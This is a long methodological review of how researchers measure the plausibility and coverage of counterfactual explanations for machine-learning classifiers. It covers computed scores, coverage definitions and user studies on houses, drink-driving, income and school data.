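Van Looveren and Klaise's argument is only partly circular. Their VLK search pulls a counterfactual toward a prototype of its new class, and IM1 then measures closeness to that class. But IM1 uses separate autoencoders, and the search method did not guarantee the result. A search that directly minimised the rebuilding error got an average IM1 of 1.36, while a search that used the prototype term instead got 1.16, where lower means closer. This is evidence that the prototype term does more to bring a counterfactual near its class, but it doesn't show whether people care about that closeness.

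A plausibility test avoids circularity if a counterfactual can satisfy the method's own formula and still fail the test. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, a study of computer-generated retinal images, uses such a test. Seven ophthalmologists and four AI researchers saw three images for up to 20 seconds and had to pick out the one that a model had generated. An image that the doctors found obviously fake would fail, however high its likelihood score. Three of the participants were also authors, which is a weakness, although knowing the method should if anything have helped them spot the fakes.

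### Which distance, and how close is close enough?

Researchers also have to choose a distance measure to judge closeness to the query, and the choice can reverse the result. The audit's example is a signal recorded over time, labelled an EEG (a recording of brain activity). The label is probably a slip, because the matching figure in *Instance-Based Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Classification* (Delaney, Greene and Keane, 2020) shows heartbeat data.

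The signal has two counterfactuals. One is the nearest unlike neighbour, a real recording at an L1 distance of 38.29 from the query. The other is a synthetic recording from Wachter and colleagues' search, at a distance of 3.88. The synthetic recording changes much less of the signal but has an unnatural spike, and a one-class SVM, a program that learns a boundary around the training data, classed it as out-of-distribution. The auditors doubted, without asking any users, that users would find either recording plausible.

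It is easy to see why the L1 distance misses a spike. Take an invented signal with 100 points and change it in two ways:

| Change | L1 distance (sum of changes) | L2 distance (root of summed squares) | Largest single change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise every point by 0.4 | 40 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Raise one point by 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The spike scores ten times better on L1 distance, the same on L2 distance, and ten times worse on the largest single change. Delaney, Greene and Keane saw a similar reversal on real data, where Wachter and colleagues' search scored better than the real neighbours on L1 and L2 distance but consistently worse on the largest single change.

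The choice of out-of-distribution detector matters just as much. The same researchers applied four detectors to counterfactuals from their own method, which starts from a real case and moves it toward the query. On the Chinatown dataset, LOF flagged none of the counterfactuals, a one-class SVM flagged 7%, and an isolation forest, which checks how easily random cuts separate a point from the rest, flagged 37%. On the Gunpoint dataset, their method scored better than Wachter and colleagues' search on three detectors but slightly worse on LOF. Delaney, Greene and Keane concede that such detectors "can be an imperfect proxy for plausibility".

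Researchers also have to choose a threshold for an acceptable score. The *ACE* search sets it at an LOF of 1.5, which would reject the one-room loft and keep the house with 2.312 rooms. In one version of their method, Černý and colleagues accept only counterfactuals that are at least as likely as the median training case. This may be a reasonable setting for a search, but as a definition of plausibility it would make about half of the real users in the training data implausible.

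A cut-off that matched people's judgements would have to be based on those judgements. The auditors knew of no user study that showed which distance measure best matches how different a query and a counterfactual seem to people. Related work gives little reason to expect that a measure chosen without such a study would match well. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* cites research on reconstructed images in which standard metrics agreed poorly with people's judgements of whether they could recognise the picture.

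### What recent papers do

Researchers still commonly compute plausibility. *ElliCE* (2026) presents a method for generating counterfactuals that should stay valid across many similarly accurate models, and compares their plausibility by LOF. PROPLACE, a rival method designed for plausibility, gets better LOF scores but is less robust. *CONFEX* (2025) also uses LOF, but labels each case +1 if it is normal or −1 if it is an outlier, then averages the labels over 100 test points. An average of 0.8 would mean 90 normal cases and ten outliers. Both papers call their score LOF, but a higher score means lower plausibility in *ElliCE* and higher plausibility in *CONFEX*.

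In *Fair Recourse for All*, Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues (2026) count a counterfactual as plausible if its values fall within the range seen in the data and no detector flags it as an outlier. They make plausibility in this sense part of the reward that trains their system, and they report that the system preserves it, among other qualities, on three benchmark datasets.

*Counterfactual Training* (2026) trains the classifier itself to produce more plausible counterfactuals, rather than changing how they are searched for. Its evidence is a computed implausibility score, which fell by almost 60% on one dataset and around 10% on three others, with no significant change on two more. For handwritten digits, the score fell by only about 6% on average, yet in the examples the researchers looked at, the new classifier's counterfactuals seemed to be recognisable digits and the ordinary classifier's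 did not. This evidence is weak because they showed examples for only one randomly chosen digit. Still, if a 6% drop can accompany a difference that visible, we can't infer from a 60% drop on another dataset how its counterfactuals would look to a reader.

The plausibility results in these four papers come from formulas, apart from one visual check of some digits. Černý and colleagues went further and ran a user study on a system that offers bank customers cashback at shops, because they thought the customers themselves could best judge whether an explanation was relevant.

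Some researchers see little need for evidence when a method uses real cases. According to *What-If Explanations Over Time* (2026), a survey of counterfactuals for data recorded over time, methods based on real examples "naturally preserve plausibility". *ElliCE* likewise describes some of its counterfactuals as lying on the data manifold, the region that real cases occupy, "by construction". They may lie on the manifold, but Suh and colleagues didn't accept a similar argument as validation when papers skipped human experiments on the grounds that their methods were explainable by design.

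### What the scores are good for

Researchers still have decent reasons to compute scores. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) points out that user studies are expensive and slow, particularly when the participants have to be experts. Van Looveren and Klaise generated 1,500 counterfactuals for each of six searches, and few researchers could get doctors or loan officers to rate all 9,000 every time a setting changes. Scores are also repeatable. When Hvilshøj and colleagues retrained the scoring networks ten times for each pixel range, the same method came out best on each score.

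Scores can reveal faults that people would miss. In one of Van Looveren and Klaise's experiments, each case was a list of 30 measurements of cell nuclei, including the average radius and the worst radius. If the worst radius goes up, the average should usually go up too. If a counterfactual changed only one of them, a patient wouldn't notice, and a busy doctor might not either. Adding the prototype term made the search change related measurements together more often, and IM1 fell by 55%.

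Adversarial perturbations in images are even harder to detect. A person may rate the altered picture as fully realistic because it looks just like the original photograph, and IM1 can also give it a good score. Hvilshøj and colleagues therefore proposed checking whether a second classifier gives the same label, reasoning that these tiny changes work only on the model they were made for. On handwritten digits, the second classifier agreed with the first on 93% of the counterfactuals from the method with the most realistic pictures, but on only 73% of those from Wachter and colleagues' search and 38% of those from the prototype search. The check can miss a perturbation that happens to work on both classifiers.

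*Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) likewise describes computed proxies as a "necessary prerequisite" for choosing which methods to test on people, but not as a replacement for those tests.

A computed score can support a claim about the data if the researchers name the measure and the reference data. For example, Černý and colleagues tested counterfactuals on Yelp, a site where people review businesses. Their counterfactuals delete reviews from a user's history until a recommendation disappears from the top of the list. The plain search deleted 1.65 reviews on average and reached a log-likelihood of −103. Adding likelihood to the search's objective raised the log-likelihood to −89 and the average number of deletions to 2.71. In the cases where the search found an answer, requiring the median likelihood raised these figures to −78 and 4.16.

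Those numbers show that the method works as designed, and they show the trade-off involved. With natural logarithms, the step from −103 to −89 makes the average counterfactual roughly a million times more likely under the model. The numbers don't measure whether a Yelp user would notice the difference or prefer the likelier explanation to the shorter one.

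## How often does a method produce a plausible counterfactual?

Papers on counterfactual methods usually show a few examples. If the method's inventors picked them, the examples show only that the method can succeed. Examples drawn at random are better evidence, but a handful isn't enough. A method that gives a good counterfactual for only 60% of queries will succeed on all of six random queries about one time in 20. To rule out a failure rate of one in ten at the usual 5% level, a researcher would need 29 random examples with no failures.

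In *DeDUCE*, Höltgen, Schut and colleagues (2021) compared their image method, which changes one pixel at a time, with three others on six handwritten digits drawn at random. Each method had to turn each digit into a different one. The random draw included a failure that a method's inventor would be unlikely to choose when picking examples by hand. Revise, which searches among an autoencoder's codes, found no way to turn a 2 into a 6, so its space for that digit is blank.

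A fairer test runs the method on queries like those it will handle in use and measures its coverage, the share of queries that get an acceptable counterfactual. The 2021 audit found coverage results for only 22 of its 100 methods, and the researchers who reported them defined coverage differently. The auditors considered this a serious gap because people tend to lose trust in an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, so users may reject even a method that only sometimes produces absurd counterfactuals.

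### Counting the cases a dataset can explain

Keane and Smyth, who were two of the four auditors, had already proposed an exact definition in 2020. It starts from a relation, explains(c, c′), which holds if case c can serve as an explanation for case c′. In a counterfactual explanation, c′ is the query and c is the counterfactual. For a dataset C, they define a coverage set and a coverage score:

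$$\text{XP Coverage Set}(C)=\{c'\in C \mid \exists\, c\in C\setminus\{c'\}:\ \text{explains}(c,c')\}$$

$$\text{XP Coverage}(C)=\frac{|\text{XP Coverage Set}(C)|}{|C|}$$

The coverage set contains every case that at least one other case explains, and coverage is the size of that set as a share of the dataset. Neither formula defines when one case explains another. Keane and Smyth required c to belong to a different class from c′ and differ from it in at most two features. They call a counterfactual that meets these conditions "good".

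The table applies the rule to ten invented drinkers using an app like the one in Keane and Smyth's drink-driving example. For each drinker, the last two columns list those from the other class who differ in at most two features and those who differ in exactly three.

| Drinker | Weight (kg) | Sex | Stomach | Units | Hours | Result | Two or fewer | Exactly three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
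| 1 | 80 | M | empty | 6 | 1 | over | 6 | 7 |
| 2 | 80 | M | empty | 7 | 1 | over | 6 | 7 |
| 3 | 60 | F | empty | 4 | 2 | over | – | 8, 9 |
| 4 | 95 | M | full | 10 | 3 | over | – | 6, 7, 8, 10 |
| 5 | 70 | F | full | 8 | 2 | over | – | 8, 10 |
| 6 | 80 | M | empty | 6 | 3 | under | 1, 2 | 4 |
| 7 | 85 | M | full | 3 | 1 | under | – | 1, 2, 4 |
| 8 | 60 | F | full | 2 | 3 | under | – | 3, 4, 5 |
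| 9 | 75 | F | empty | 1 | 4 | under | – | 3 |
| 10 | 90 | M | full | 5 | 2 | under | – | 4, 5 |

Only drinkers 1, 2 and 6 have a good counterfactual. The coverage set is therefore {1, 2, 6}, and coverage is 3/10, or 30%.

### Pairs and cases

Keane and Smyth's survey of 20 datasets, which found so few good counterfactuals, counted pairs rather than measuring coverage in this sense. The ten drinkers form 25 pairs with one person over the limit and one under it, and only two of those pairs (1 with 6, and 2 with 6) meet the rule. These two are 8% of the pairs, but they cover 30% of the drinkers.

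In the real data, the share of good pairs rounded to 0% in 17 of the 20 datasets. It was 0.3% in Iris, a set of flower measurements, and in a set of voting records, and 1.5% in the blood-alcohol data. Because the blood-alcohol data contain 9,291 cases and about 19 million pairs, 1.5% is still roughly 285,000 good pairs, or about 61 good counterfactuals per drinker on average. Some drinkers may have hundreds and others none. Keane and Smyth don't report the coverage of this dataset, but it would be close to 100% if the pairs were spread at all evenly.

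Abalone, a dataset of 4,177 shellfish, is another example. Its share of good pairs rounds to 0%, yet just over 20% of the shellfish have a good counterfactual when measurements within 0.02 of each other count as equal. As few as 418 good pairs out of 15.6 million could give that many shellfish a good counterfactual.

The share of pairs is therefore a poor guide to how likely a given query is to have a good counterfactual. Keane and Smyth were still right that good counterfactuals are scarce. In a dataset of liver patients, only 4% of cases had one, even with a tolerance of 0.025. The average across the five datasets they studied more closely was about 11%.

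### Building the missing counterfactuals

To remedy this, they built new counterfactuals modelled on the few good ones. For example, the query could be Drinker 3, a woman over the limit who has no good counterfactual in the data.

1. The program collects every good pair in the data. Keane and Smyth call such a pair an explanation case, and either member can play the part of the query.
2. It finds the pair whose query is most like the new one. Drinker 3 is more like drinker 1 than drinker 2, so the program picks the pair of 1 and 6.
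3. It copies the features that differ within the pair from the counterfactual, and takes everything else from the new query. Drinkers 1 and 6 differ only in hours, so the candidate is drinker 3 with three hours instead of two.
4. It runs the classifier on the candidate. If the class changes, the program has its counterfactual. Suppose the app still puts her over the limit.
5. It then tries other values for the same features, taking them from real cases in the counterfactual's class, nearest to the query first. Drinker 8 also took three hours, which doesn't help. Drinker 9 took four, and with four hours the app puts drinker 3 under the limit.

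The explanation is then "If you had drunk the same amount over four hours, you would have been under the limit." If no real value changes the class, the program returns nothing.

Keane and Smyth tested this on five datasets, setting aside a tenth of the cases at a time as queries. Copying from the most similar pair (steps 1 to 4) raised average coverage from about 11% to just over 40%. Adding step 5 raised it to almost 94%. In a dataset of 6,400 wines, only 6% had a good counterfactual to begin with, but 559 explanation cases were enough to produce one for almost 90%.

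The new counterfactuals from the copying step were on average about 20% farther from the query than the good counterfactuals already in the data, and 55% farther for the liver patients. When both steps produced a counterfactual and the researchers kept the nearer one, the average distance was shorter than for the existing ones in all five datasets.

The 94% figure is partly circular, because the program changes at most two features by design and a candidate can fail only on validity. The figure therefore measures how often changing one or two features to values from real cases was enough to change the model's output. Many searches do worse, but nobody had judged whether the results made sense.

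Smyth and Keane (2021), in *A Few Good Counterfactuals*, extended the method to build candidates from up to 100 of the most similar explanation cases instead of one, keep all the valid ones and rank them by closeness to the query. A candidate must now also fall in the same class as the case it copies from. For example, if wines come in seven grades and the program copies from a grade 6 wine, the candidate must be classified as grade 6, whereas the older version accepted any change of grade.

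On each of ten datasets, coverage passed 80% once the program had enough explanation cases to draw on. On average, this was nearly twice the older method's coverage under the same conditions. Since coverage can't exceed 100%, the older method's coverage must have been only around 50% on a typical dataset, far below its earlier 94%. Some of the datasets were different, the check was stricter, and Smyth and Keane capped the number of explanation cases at twice the number of test queries. Any of these could explain the drop, so a coverage figure evidently depends on the test conditions as well as the method.

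Smyth and Keane measured plausibility by closeness to the query. They considered out-of-distribution tests irrelevant because their method uses only feature values that occur in the data. But real values can still form an absurd combination, such as a 20-year-old with seven years in her job. They had not yet tested their counterfactuals on users and called user tests an important next step.

### Counterfactuals with no real case behind them

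Other researchers have counted bad counterfactuals instead of good ones. The most cited figures come from *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2019). A classifier can make odd predictions where it has little data. It may predict "approve" in a small region surrounded by "refuse" predictions, even though the region contains no approved customers. A search for the smallest change can easily land in such a region. Laugel and colleagues call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training case of the same class without crossing the decision boundary, so a counterfactual in one of these empty regions is unjustified.

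They looked for pockets by scattering random points around each query, out as far as the nearest correctly classified case from the other class. They kept the points that the model put in that class and linked those that lay close together. If no chain of links connected a point to a correctly classified training case, even after they widened the search, they counted the point as unjustified. Between 29% and 81% of queries, depending on the dataset and model, had at least one such point nearby.

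That measures only the risk, since a method might avoid the pockets of unjustified points. Laugel and colleagues therefore ran three methods, but only on queries where at least a quarter of the nearby counterfactual points were unjustified. The table gives the share of each method's counterfactuals that were unjustified, calculated from their figures for justified ones.

| Data and model | HCLS | Growing Spheres | LORE |
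|---|---|---|---|
| Iris (flowers), random forest | 37% | 37% | 30% |
| Half-moons (artificial), random forest | 17% | 33% | 17% |
| Boston house prices, support vector classifier | 5% | 7% | 0% |
| Boston house prices, random forest | 14% | 16% | 0% |
| Criminal reoffending, random forest | 6% | 6% | 2% |

Later papers have misreported this. The 2021 audit gives a maximum of 36%, which doesn't appear in the original results. Delaney and colleagues give 30% "for some domains", which matches one method on Iris but isn't the maximum either. More seriously, both describe the counterfactuals as out-of-distribution, and neither mentions that the test included only high-risk queries. The rate over all queries would probably be lower. Iris is a particularly weak basis for a headline figure because it has only 150 flowers and the average risk among its test cases was 0.05%. Very few test cases, if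 any, should have reached the 25% threshold, and Laugel and colleagues don't report how many did.

A justified counterfactual can still be far from plausible. Laugel and colleagues point out that some models, such as logistic regression, have no unjustified counterfactuals by design. The same is true of the simple scoring formula in the loan example. It has one straight boundary and no pockets, so a path connects every approved point to the real approved customers, even the point for a 20-year-old who earns a billion pounds. The test can detect predictions that the data don't support, but it can't detect implausible counterfactuals in a region connected to the data.

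The risk of unjustified counterfactuals depends on the model at least as much as on the search. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *Unjustified Classification Regions and Counterfactual Explanation*, found that the choice of learning algorithm strongly affected how vulnerable a classifier was to them, and that counterfactual methods could reduce the risk by searching farther from the query. A researcher who wants fewer unjustified counterfactuals may therefore have to accept less proximity.

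### Searches that find nothing

Methods sometimes fail to produce a counterfactual. Höltgen and colleagues took 500 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and tried to use each of four methods to turn every image into each of the nine other digits. Revise failed in 26.8% of its 4,500 runs, while the other three methods failed in between 0% and 3%. Delaney and colleagues cite this study for a 22% failure rate for Revise, but that figure (22.2% in the original) comes from a table of trial settings, not the main test.

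A method's failure rate depends partly on the settings chosen for it. Revise, for example, has a weight that controls how strongly the search stays close to the original picture. At a tenth of the chosen weight, Revise failed 12% to 16% of the time, but the pictures it found were too far from the originals to be useful. At ten times the chosen weight, it failed in more than 75% of runs.

Failures can also distort the other scores. In the main test, Revise had the best average on a computed measure of realism, but Höltgen and colleagues averaged only the runs in which all four methods found a counterfactual. This is a fair way to compare images, but it leaves out more than a quarter of the runs, including every one in which Revise failed. Those may well have been the hardest, and a method can score very well when its failures on difficult queries are excluded.

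How hard it is to produce a counterfactual depends on the target class as well as the query. Turning a 4 into a 9 takes a few strokes, while turning it into a 0 means redrawing it. In *Does Target Class Matter?*, Kareem, Bosman and colleagues ran five methods on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, with 100 images for every target class. On the digits, the methods' average success rates ranged from 27% to 69%. PIECE, which was designed to produce plausible counterfactuals, had the lowest rate. On the photographs, PIECE succeeded 75% of the time, while the two simpler methods that use the same kind of image generator reached 98% and 99%. Kareem and colleagues concluded that testing only one target class can be misleading.

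The failures were traced to searches that ran out of time, search spaces that were too narrow and software problems. One program failed on almost every image when the classifier had been converted from another file format, but otherwise worked normally. A low success rate therefore does not always mean that the idea behind a method is flawed.

The clearest recent figures for tables of data come from Bielefeld University. For *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, the researchers needed counterfactuals to show to participants, so they ran Van Looveren and Klaise's prototype search on every case in three test sets:

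| Test set | Cases | Valid counterfactuals | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms (edible or poisonous) | 1,625 | 755 | 46% |
| Obesity levels | 423 | 211 | 50% |
| Heart disease | 60 | 25 | 42% |
| Total | 2,108 | 991 | 47% |

The search failed for more than half of the cases, even though validity is a weak requirement. With only 60 heart patients, the success rate among similar patients could be anywhere from about 30% to 54%, but the mushroom figure is precise to within a few points. Plausible coverage can't exceed these validity rates. It would be 47% if people found every valid counterfactual plausible, and less than 24% if they accepted half. The participants' ratings don't reflect the failed searches, because the researchers sampled the study's counterfactuals from the successful ones.

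The same prototype search failed in only 0.09% of runs in Höltgen and colleagues' test, whereas Kareem and colleagues, using the same software library and the same collection of digits, got a success rate of 67%. Much of the gap probably arises because Höltgen and colleagues counted a run as a failure only if the method returned no candidate. They also report that the classifier's confidence in the requested digit averaged 0.42 for the pictures from this search and was often close to zero, so many of the pictures cannot have reached the requested class. A failure rate is hard to interpret unless the researchers state whether an invalid answer counts as a failure.

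### Why two features?

The rates of failed and unjustified counterfactuals can show that a method is bad, but a researcher needs a definition of a good counterfactual to show that it is good. Keane and Smyth chose their own definition and justified it with experiments on category learning, in which people sorting unfamiliar items preferred categories that differed in a single feature. But sorting items is a different task from judging an explanation, and Keane and Smyth acknowledge that nobody had specifically tested the preference for sparsity in explanations of AI. They add that the preference may not hold when people know that the features depend on each other, as most features in a loan application or a medical record do.

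The rule also accepts some counterfactuals that the paper proposing it describes as implausible. The paper's two examples of implausible advice are "if you earned $1M, you would get the loan" and "if you changed your gender, you would get the loan". Each changes one feature. If the bank's records included a millionaire who otherwise matched the applicant, that record would count as a good counterfactual and add to the coverage score.

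Other researchers have drawn the line elsewhere. According to the 2021 audit, most don't commit to a number, and the few who do range from one or two features to somewhere between eight and 30. The audit also cites user studies in which people did not prefer a single difference and responded better to two or three. That would be a reason to allow three, and in the blood-alcohol data the change is dramatic:

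| Differences allowed | Share of blood-alcohol pairs that count as good |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 1.5% |
| 3 | 24.5% |
| 4 | 27.5% |

Raising the limit from two differences to three makes good pairs 16 times as common, with the same drinkers and the same model. For the ten invented drinkers, it raises coverage from 30% to 100%. Among the other 19 datasets, though, allowing three differences lifts the share of good pairs above 1% only for Iris (from 0.3% to 9.1%) and the voting records (from 0.3% to 1.2%). In most of them, nearly all pairs differ in five or more features, so either limit yields few good pairs. Smyth and Keane's program also followed similar trends whether they allowed two differences or three.

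The coverage formula works with any definition of "explains", so the formula is not at fault here. If the definition is "differs in at most two features", coverage measures sparsity. It measures plausibility only if the definition is based on people's judgements of which cases explain which others. The auditors called for a definition with psychological backing.

The two-feature rule is symmetric, so if drinker 6 explains drinker 1, then drinker 1 explains drinker 6. People's judgements may not be symmetric. They may accept a 40-year-old as an explanation for a 20-year-old but not the reverse, because people can't get younger. A researcher would then have to ask about each pair in both directions and record which case is the query. The audit reverses the letters in explains(c, c′), making c the query. This makes no difference under the two-feature rule, but it would matter if people's answers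 replaced the rule.

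## Do people rate the counterfactuals of plausibility-seeking methods as more realistic?

Only a few research teams have shown people counterfactuals from competing methods and asked how realistic each one seems. They mostly found that people rated counterfactuals from plausibility-seeking methods as more realistic than those from methods that search for the closest counterfactual. But the gaps were often small, and in some studies the design could explain them.

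### A search that prefers ordinary houses

Förster and colleagues ran one of the better-designed tests, on a method of their own. They imagined a website that suggests a price range to people who want to sell a house. They used data on 44,957 German houses that owners had listed for sale online to train a neural network to put each house into one of eight price ranges. The network was right for 82% of the houses held back for testing. A counterfactual in this setting is a similar house that the network puts in a different price range.

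Written out, the weighted sum of density and distance penalties that their search minimises is:

$$\min_{x'}\;\frac{\alpha}{\mathrm{KDE}(x')}+\mu\left(\sum_{n}\frac{|x'_n-x_n|}{\mathrm{MAD}_n}+\beta\sum_{c}d_c(x'_c,x_c)\right)\quad\text{subject to } f(x')=y'$$

A kernel density estimate (KDE) places a small smooth bump on every house in the data and adds up the bumps, so it is high where many similar houses exist. The penalty divides by this density, so doubling the density from 0.01 to 0.02 cuts 1/KDE from 100 to 50, while doubling it from 1 to 2 only cuts 1/KDE from 1 to 0.5. The search therefore gains much more by leaving empty regions than by moving from an ordinary house to an even more ordinary one.

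The first sum in the brackets is Wachter and colleagues' scaled distance for numbers such as floor space. The second handles categories such as the type of heating, which have no natural scale. To estimate how easily one category could turn into another, Förster and colleagues swapped the two in data on real houses and checked how much the density changed. If the most likely chain of swaps between two categories has probability $p$, the distance is $1/p-1$. The distance is therefore 0 for a certain change and 3 for a change with a probability of 0.25. The researchers also ruled out some changes by hand, such as going from "ripe for demolition" to "mint condition" in one step. The weights $\alpha$, $\mu$ and $\beta$ balance the parts, and the researchers set $\alpha$ at 2.5 times $\mu$.

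One of their examples is a house from 1958 that needs renovating, with 163 square metres of living space, central heating and two parking spaces. The network predicts a price of €200,000 to €350,000. In the counterfactual, the house is well kept and has 170 square metres, floor heating and four parking spaces, and the predicted price is €600,000 to €800,000. It's easy to believe such a house could exist, but harder to tell which of the four changes raised the price most.

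Förster and colleagues compared their method with Wachter and colleagues' search, which has no density term. The original search can't handle categories, so they adapted it by counting each changed category as one unit of distance and running it with their own search procedure. This is a fair baseline for testing whether aiming for plausibility helps at all, but it doesn't show whether their method beats other plausibility-seeking methods, because they didn't include any. The two searches also measured changes in categories differently, so a difference in ratings may not be due entirely to the density term.

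On the computed scores, the density search found a more typical counterfactual than the baseline for 98% of 51 randomly chosen houses, and the median increase in density was 54,800%, or about 550-fold. The density search changed a median of six features, compared with three for the baseline.

### What 46 students thought of the houses

Förster and colleagues then surveyed 46 students aged 19 to 29, using only houses near their university so that the students would know the area. Each student rated ten houses from 0 to 3 for how real and how typical they seemed. Besides the counterfactuals, the students saw real houses from the data and random mixtures as controls. The researchers had drawn each feature of the mixtures separately, so a house might have the floor space of a cottage and the room count of a mansion.

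| Houses shown | Average realism | Average typicality |
|---|---|---|
| Density search | 1.78 | 1.32 |
| Closest-counterfactual search | 1.50 | 1.12 |
| Real houses | 1.70 | 1.44 |
| Random mixtures | 1.06 | 0.82 |

The density search scored higher than the baseline on both realism and typicality, and both differences were statistically significant. Among the controls, real houses scored only 0.64 points higher on realism than random mixtures, so the density search's lead of 0.28 is a little under half of that gap. On typicality, its lead of 0.20 is about a third of that gap.

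The researchers also give effect sizes of 0.59 for realism and 0.57 for typicality. If these are the usual effect sizes for the test they used, a randomly chosen realism rating of a density-search house would be higher than one of a baseline house 59% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% if there were no difference. A 550-fold increase in computed density thus produced a real but modest increase in judged realism.

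The students rated the density search's houses as slightly more realistic than real ones and slightly less typical, but neither difference was significant. With only 46 raters, this doesn't prove that the invented houses were as believable as real ones. The lack of a significant difference may partly reflect how hard the task was, since real houses got only 1.70 out of 3. An estate agent might have told them apart more easily.

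These ratings covered only the realism of the houses, so a student could give a house full marks even if the network would never have put it in the new price range. The second part of the survey came closer to testing explanations. The students saw a query and a counterfactual side by side and rated, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that "The houses differ exactly in the variables that explain the difference in price." They also rated whether the two houses differed in too many features.

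The density search's counterfactual got the higher average suitability rating in 63% of the pairs, and it also came out as less sparse in 63%. Both results had p-values below 0.1 but apparently not below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the evidence that people found these explanations more suitable is weaker than the evidence on realism.

The wording of the suitability question also matters, because the students couldn't look inside the network and could only answer from what they believed about house prices. If the network had learned to overvalue parking spaces, students might have rated a counterfactual poorly for accurately revealing this. A high rating shows that an explanation matches these students' beliefs about houses near their university, which may or may not match how the model works.

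### How many changes do people like?

The same group had already studied how many changed features people want to see. In *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations*, the audit of 100 methods, Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021) credit the group's 2020 work with the first direct tests of sparsity. These tests varied the typical number of changes, and people much preferred two or three to one. The earlier experiments that had shown a general benefit of counterfactuals couldn't have found this, because they used only single changes.

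*Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Förster, Klier and colleagues, 2020) had 164 people evaluate explanations from several methods and found that concreteness, coherence and relevance were decisive. This suggests that a single change might not be enough, because it can be incoherent. If a house gains 60 square metres but no rooms, a reader may wonder how the extra space is used. Adding two rooms makes the counterfactual less sparse but easier to believe. *Fostering Human Agency* (Förster, Klier and colleagues, 2020) proposes a process for calibrating an explanation system to its users, which seems more sensible than fixing one number of changes for everybody.

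In the house study, the students noticed that the density search changed more features, yet they still tended to find its explanations more suitable. This doesn't show that six changes are better than three, because the two searches also differed in other ways, but it suggests that people will tolerate extra changes if the result is coherent.

Förster, Hühn and colleagues (2022) report in *User-centric explainable AI* that people found counterfactuals from a later extension of the method more realistic, typical and feasible than state-of-the-art explanations. The earlier ratings did not include feasibility. But the same group was again testing its own approach, and inventors choose the baseline, the settings and the questions. Even if they are completely honest, they are likely to put more work into tuning their own method than its rival, so a test by outsiders is especially valuable.

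### An outside test of CARE

In *Evaluating the Practicality of Counterfactual Explanations*, Spreitzer, Haned and van der Linden (2022) ran such a test, comparing Wachter and colleagues' search with CARE, a method by Rasouli and Yu. CARE looks for counterfactuals that lie near real cases and connect to them. It also models correlations between features, so that when one changes, related ones change with it. Users can set limits on what may change. Spreitzer and colleagues used Rasouli and Yu's limits, which kept gender and race fixed and allowed age only to rise. Wachter and colleagues' search had no such limits.

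The 135 respondents read about an invented person called Charlie. For 69 of them, a model had predicted that Charlie would earn less than 50,000 a year, and for the other 66, that Charlie would fail a school course. The respondents then saw counterfactuals from both methods and answered the same questions about each.

Spreitzer and colleagues wanted to know which explanations were "practical", which they defined as having five properties, drawn mostly from social science research on what people want from an explanation. The table shows what they asked about each property. Each p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the methods were really equal.

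| Property | What respondents judged | p, everyone | p, income task only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent with prior beliefs | How surprising the changes were | 0.001 | 0.95 |
| Contrastive | How well the explanation told them what Charlie needed to change | 0.002 | 0.2 |
| Selective | Whether the number of suggestions was right | below 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Selective | Whether the variety of changed features was right | below 0.001 | 0.01 |
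| Social | Whether Charlie could realistically act on the suggestions | below 0.001 | 0.5 |
| Truthful | Whether the suggestions made sense | below 0.001 | 0.8 |

Across all respondents, CARE did significantly better on every question, and 113 of the 135 preferred it when asked directly. The school task followed the same pattern, but most of CARE's advantage disappeared in the income task. There, people found the two methods about equally surprising and sensible, and they slightly favored the older search on whether Charlie could act on its advice.

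The only clear differences in the income task concerned the number and variety of suggestions. These are hard to attribute to CARE's idea of plausibility, because Spreitzer and colleagues showed five suggestions from CARE and one from its rival. If each suggestion had an independent 30% chance of seeming reasonable to a respondent, a set of five would contain at least one reasonable suggestion 83% of the time.

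Everyone also saw CARE first. Spreitzer and colleagues chose this order so that nothing would influence the ratings of CARE, and they argued that if CARE were no more practical than the second method, the two would get similar answers. But a respondent who has just read five suggestions from CARE may find the second method's single suggestion inadequate, even if it is good. The researchers could have measured this effect by showing half of the respondents the methods in the opposite order.

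The two tasks may have produced different results because the older search often changed only Charlie's age, making Charlie older in the income task and younger in the school task. Charlie could follow the first suggestion by waiting, but nobody can follow the second. Spreitzer and colleagues offer two other explanations. The school data had more features to change, and respondents may have been more demanding because failing a course seemed more serious than a prediction about income.

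If age was the main cause, much of CARE's advantage in the school task may have come from the rule that people can't get younger. A programmer could add that rule to Wachter and colleagues' search in a line or two. The study didn't test that version, so we can't tell how much of the advantage came from this rule and how much from the more elaborate parts of CARE.

### Features people can do something about

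In 2021, Lara Kirfel and Alice Liefgreen tested the role of such features by varying whether a counterfactual involved features the person could act on, features that can change, or features that can't. According to Delaney and colleagues, the type of feature affected how people judged the quality and comprehensibility of the explanations. This gives some support to methods that restrict which features may change.

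Kirfel and Liefgreen also found that the categories were often hard to define for human situations. For example, nobody can act on their age, yet the respondents in the income task seem to have accepted it. A programmer who must label every feature as actionable or not may therefore label some differently than the people who read the explanations would.

Different readers may also judge plausibility differently. In the CARE study, respondents who knew about machine learning were more inclined than the others to think that Charlie could act on the older search's suggestion. This was the only significant difference in 15 comparisons between the two groups. *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI* (2024) also found that participants' roles affected how they rated explanations. Loan applicants may therefore not rate an explanation as highly as students or people with technical training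 do.

Leaving out sensitive features can raise an explanation's ratings by hiding how the model decides. Keane and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani, in which explanations that omitted features such as race and gender misled people into trusting a model more. Those explanations were not counterfactuals, but counterfactuals could mislead people in the same way. If race is held fixed, as in the CARE study, the search can never return "If you had been white, you would have got the loan", even when that is true of the model. An applicant might find that sentence offensive and give it the lowest score for practicality, but it would tell her that the bank's model had treated her differently because of her race.

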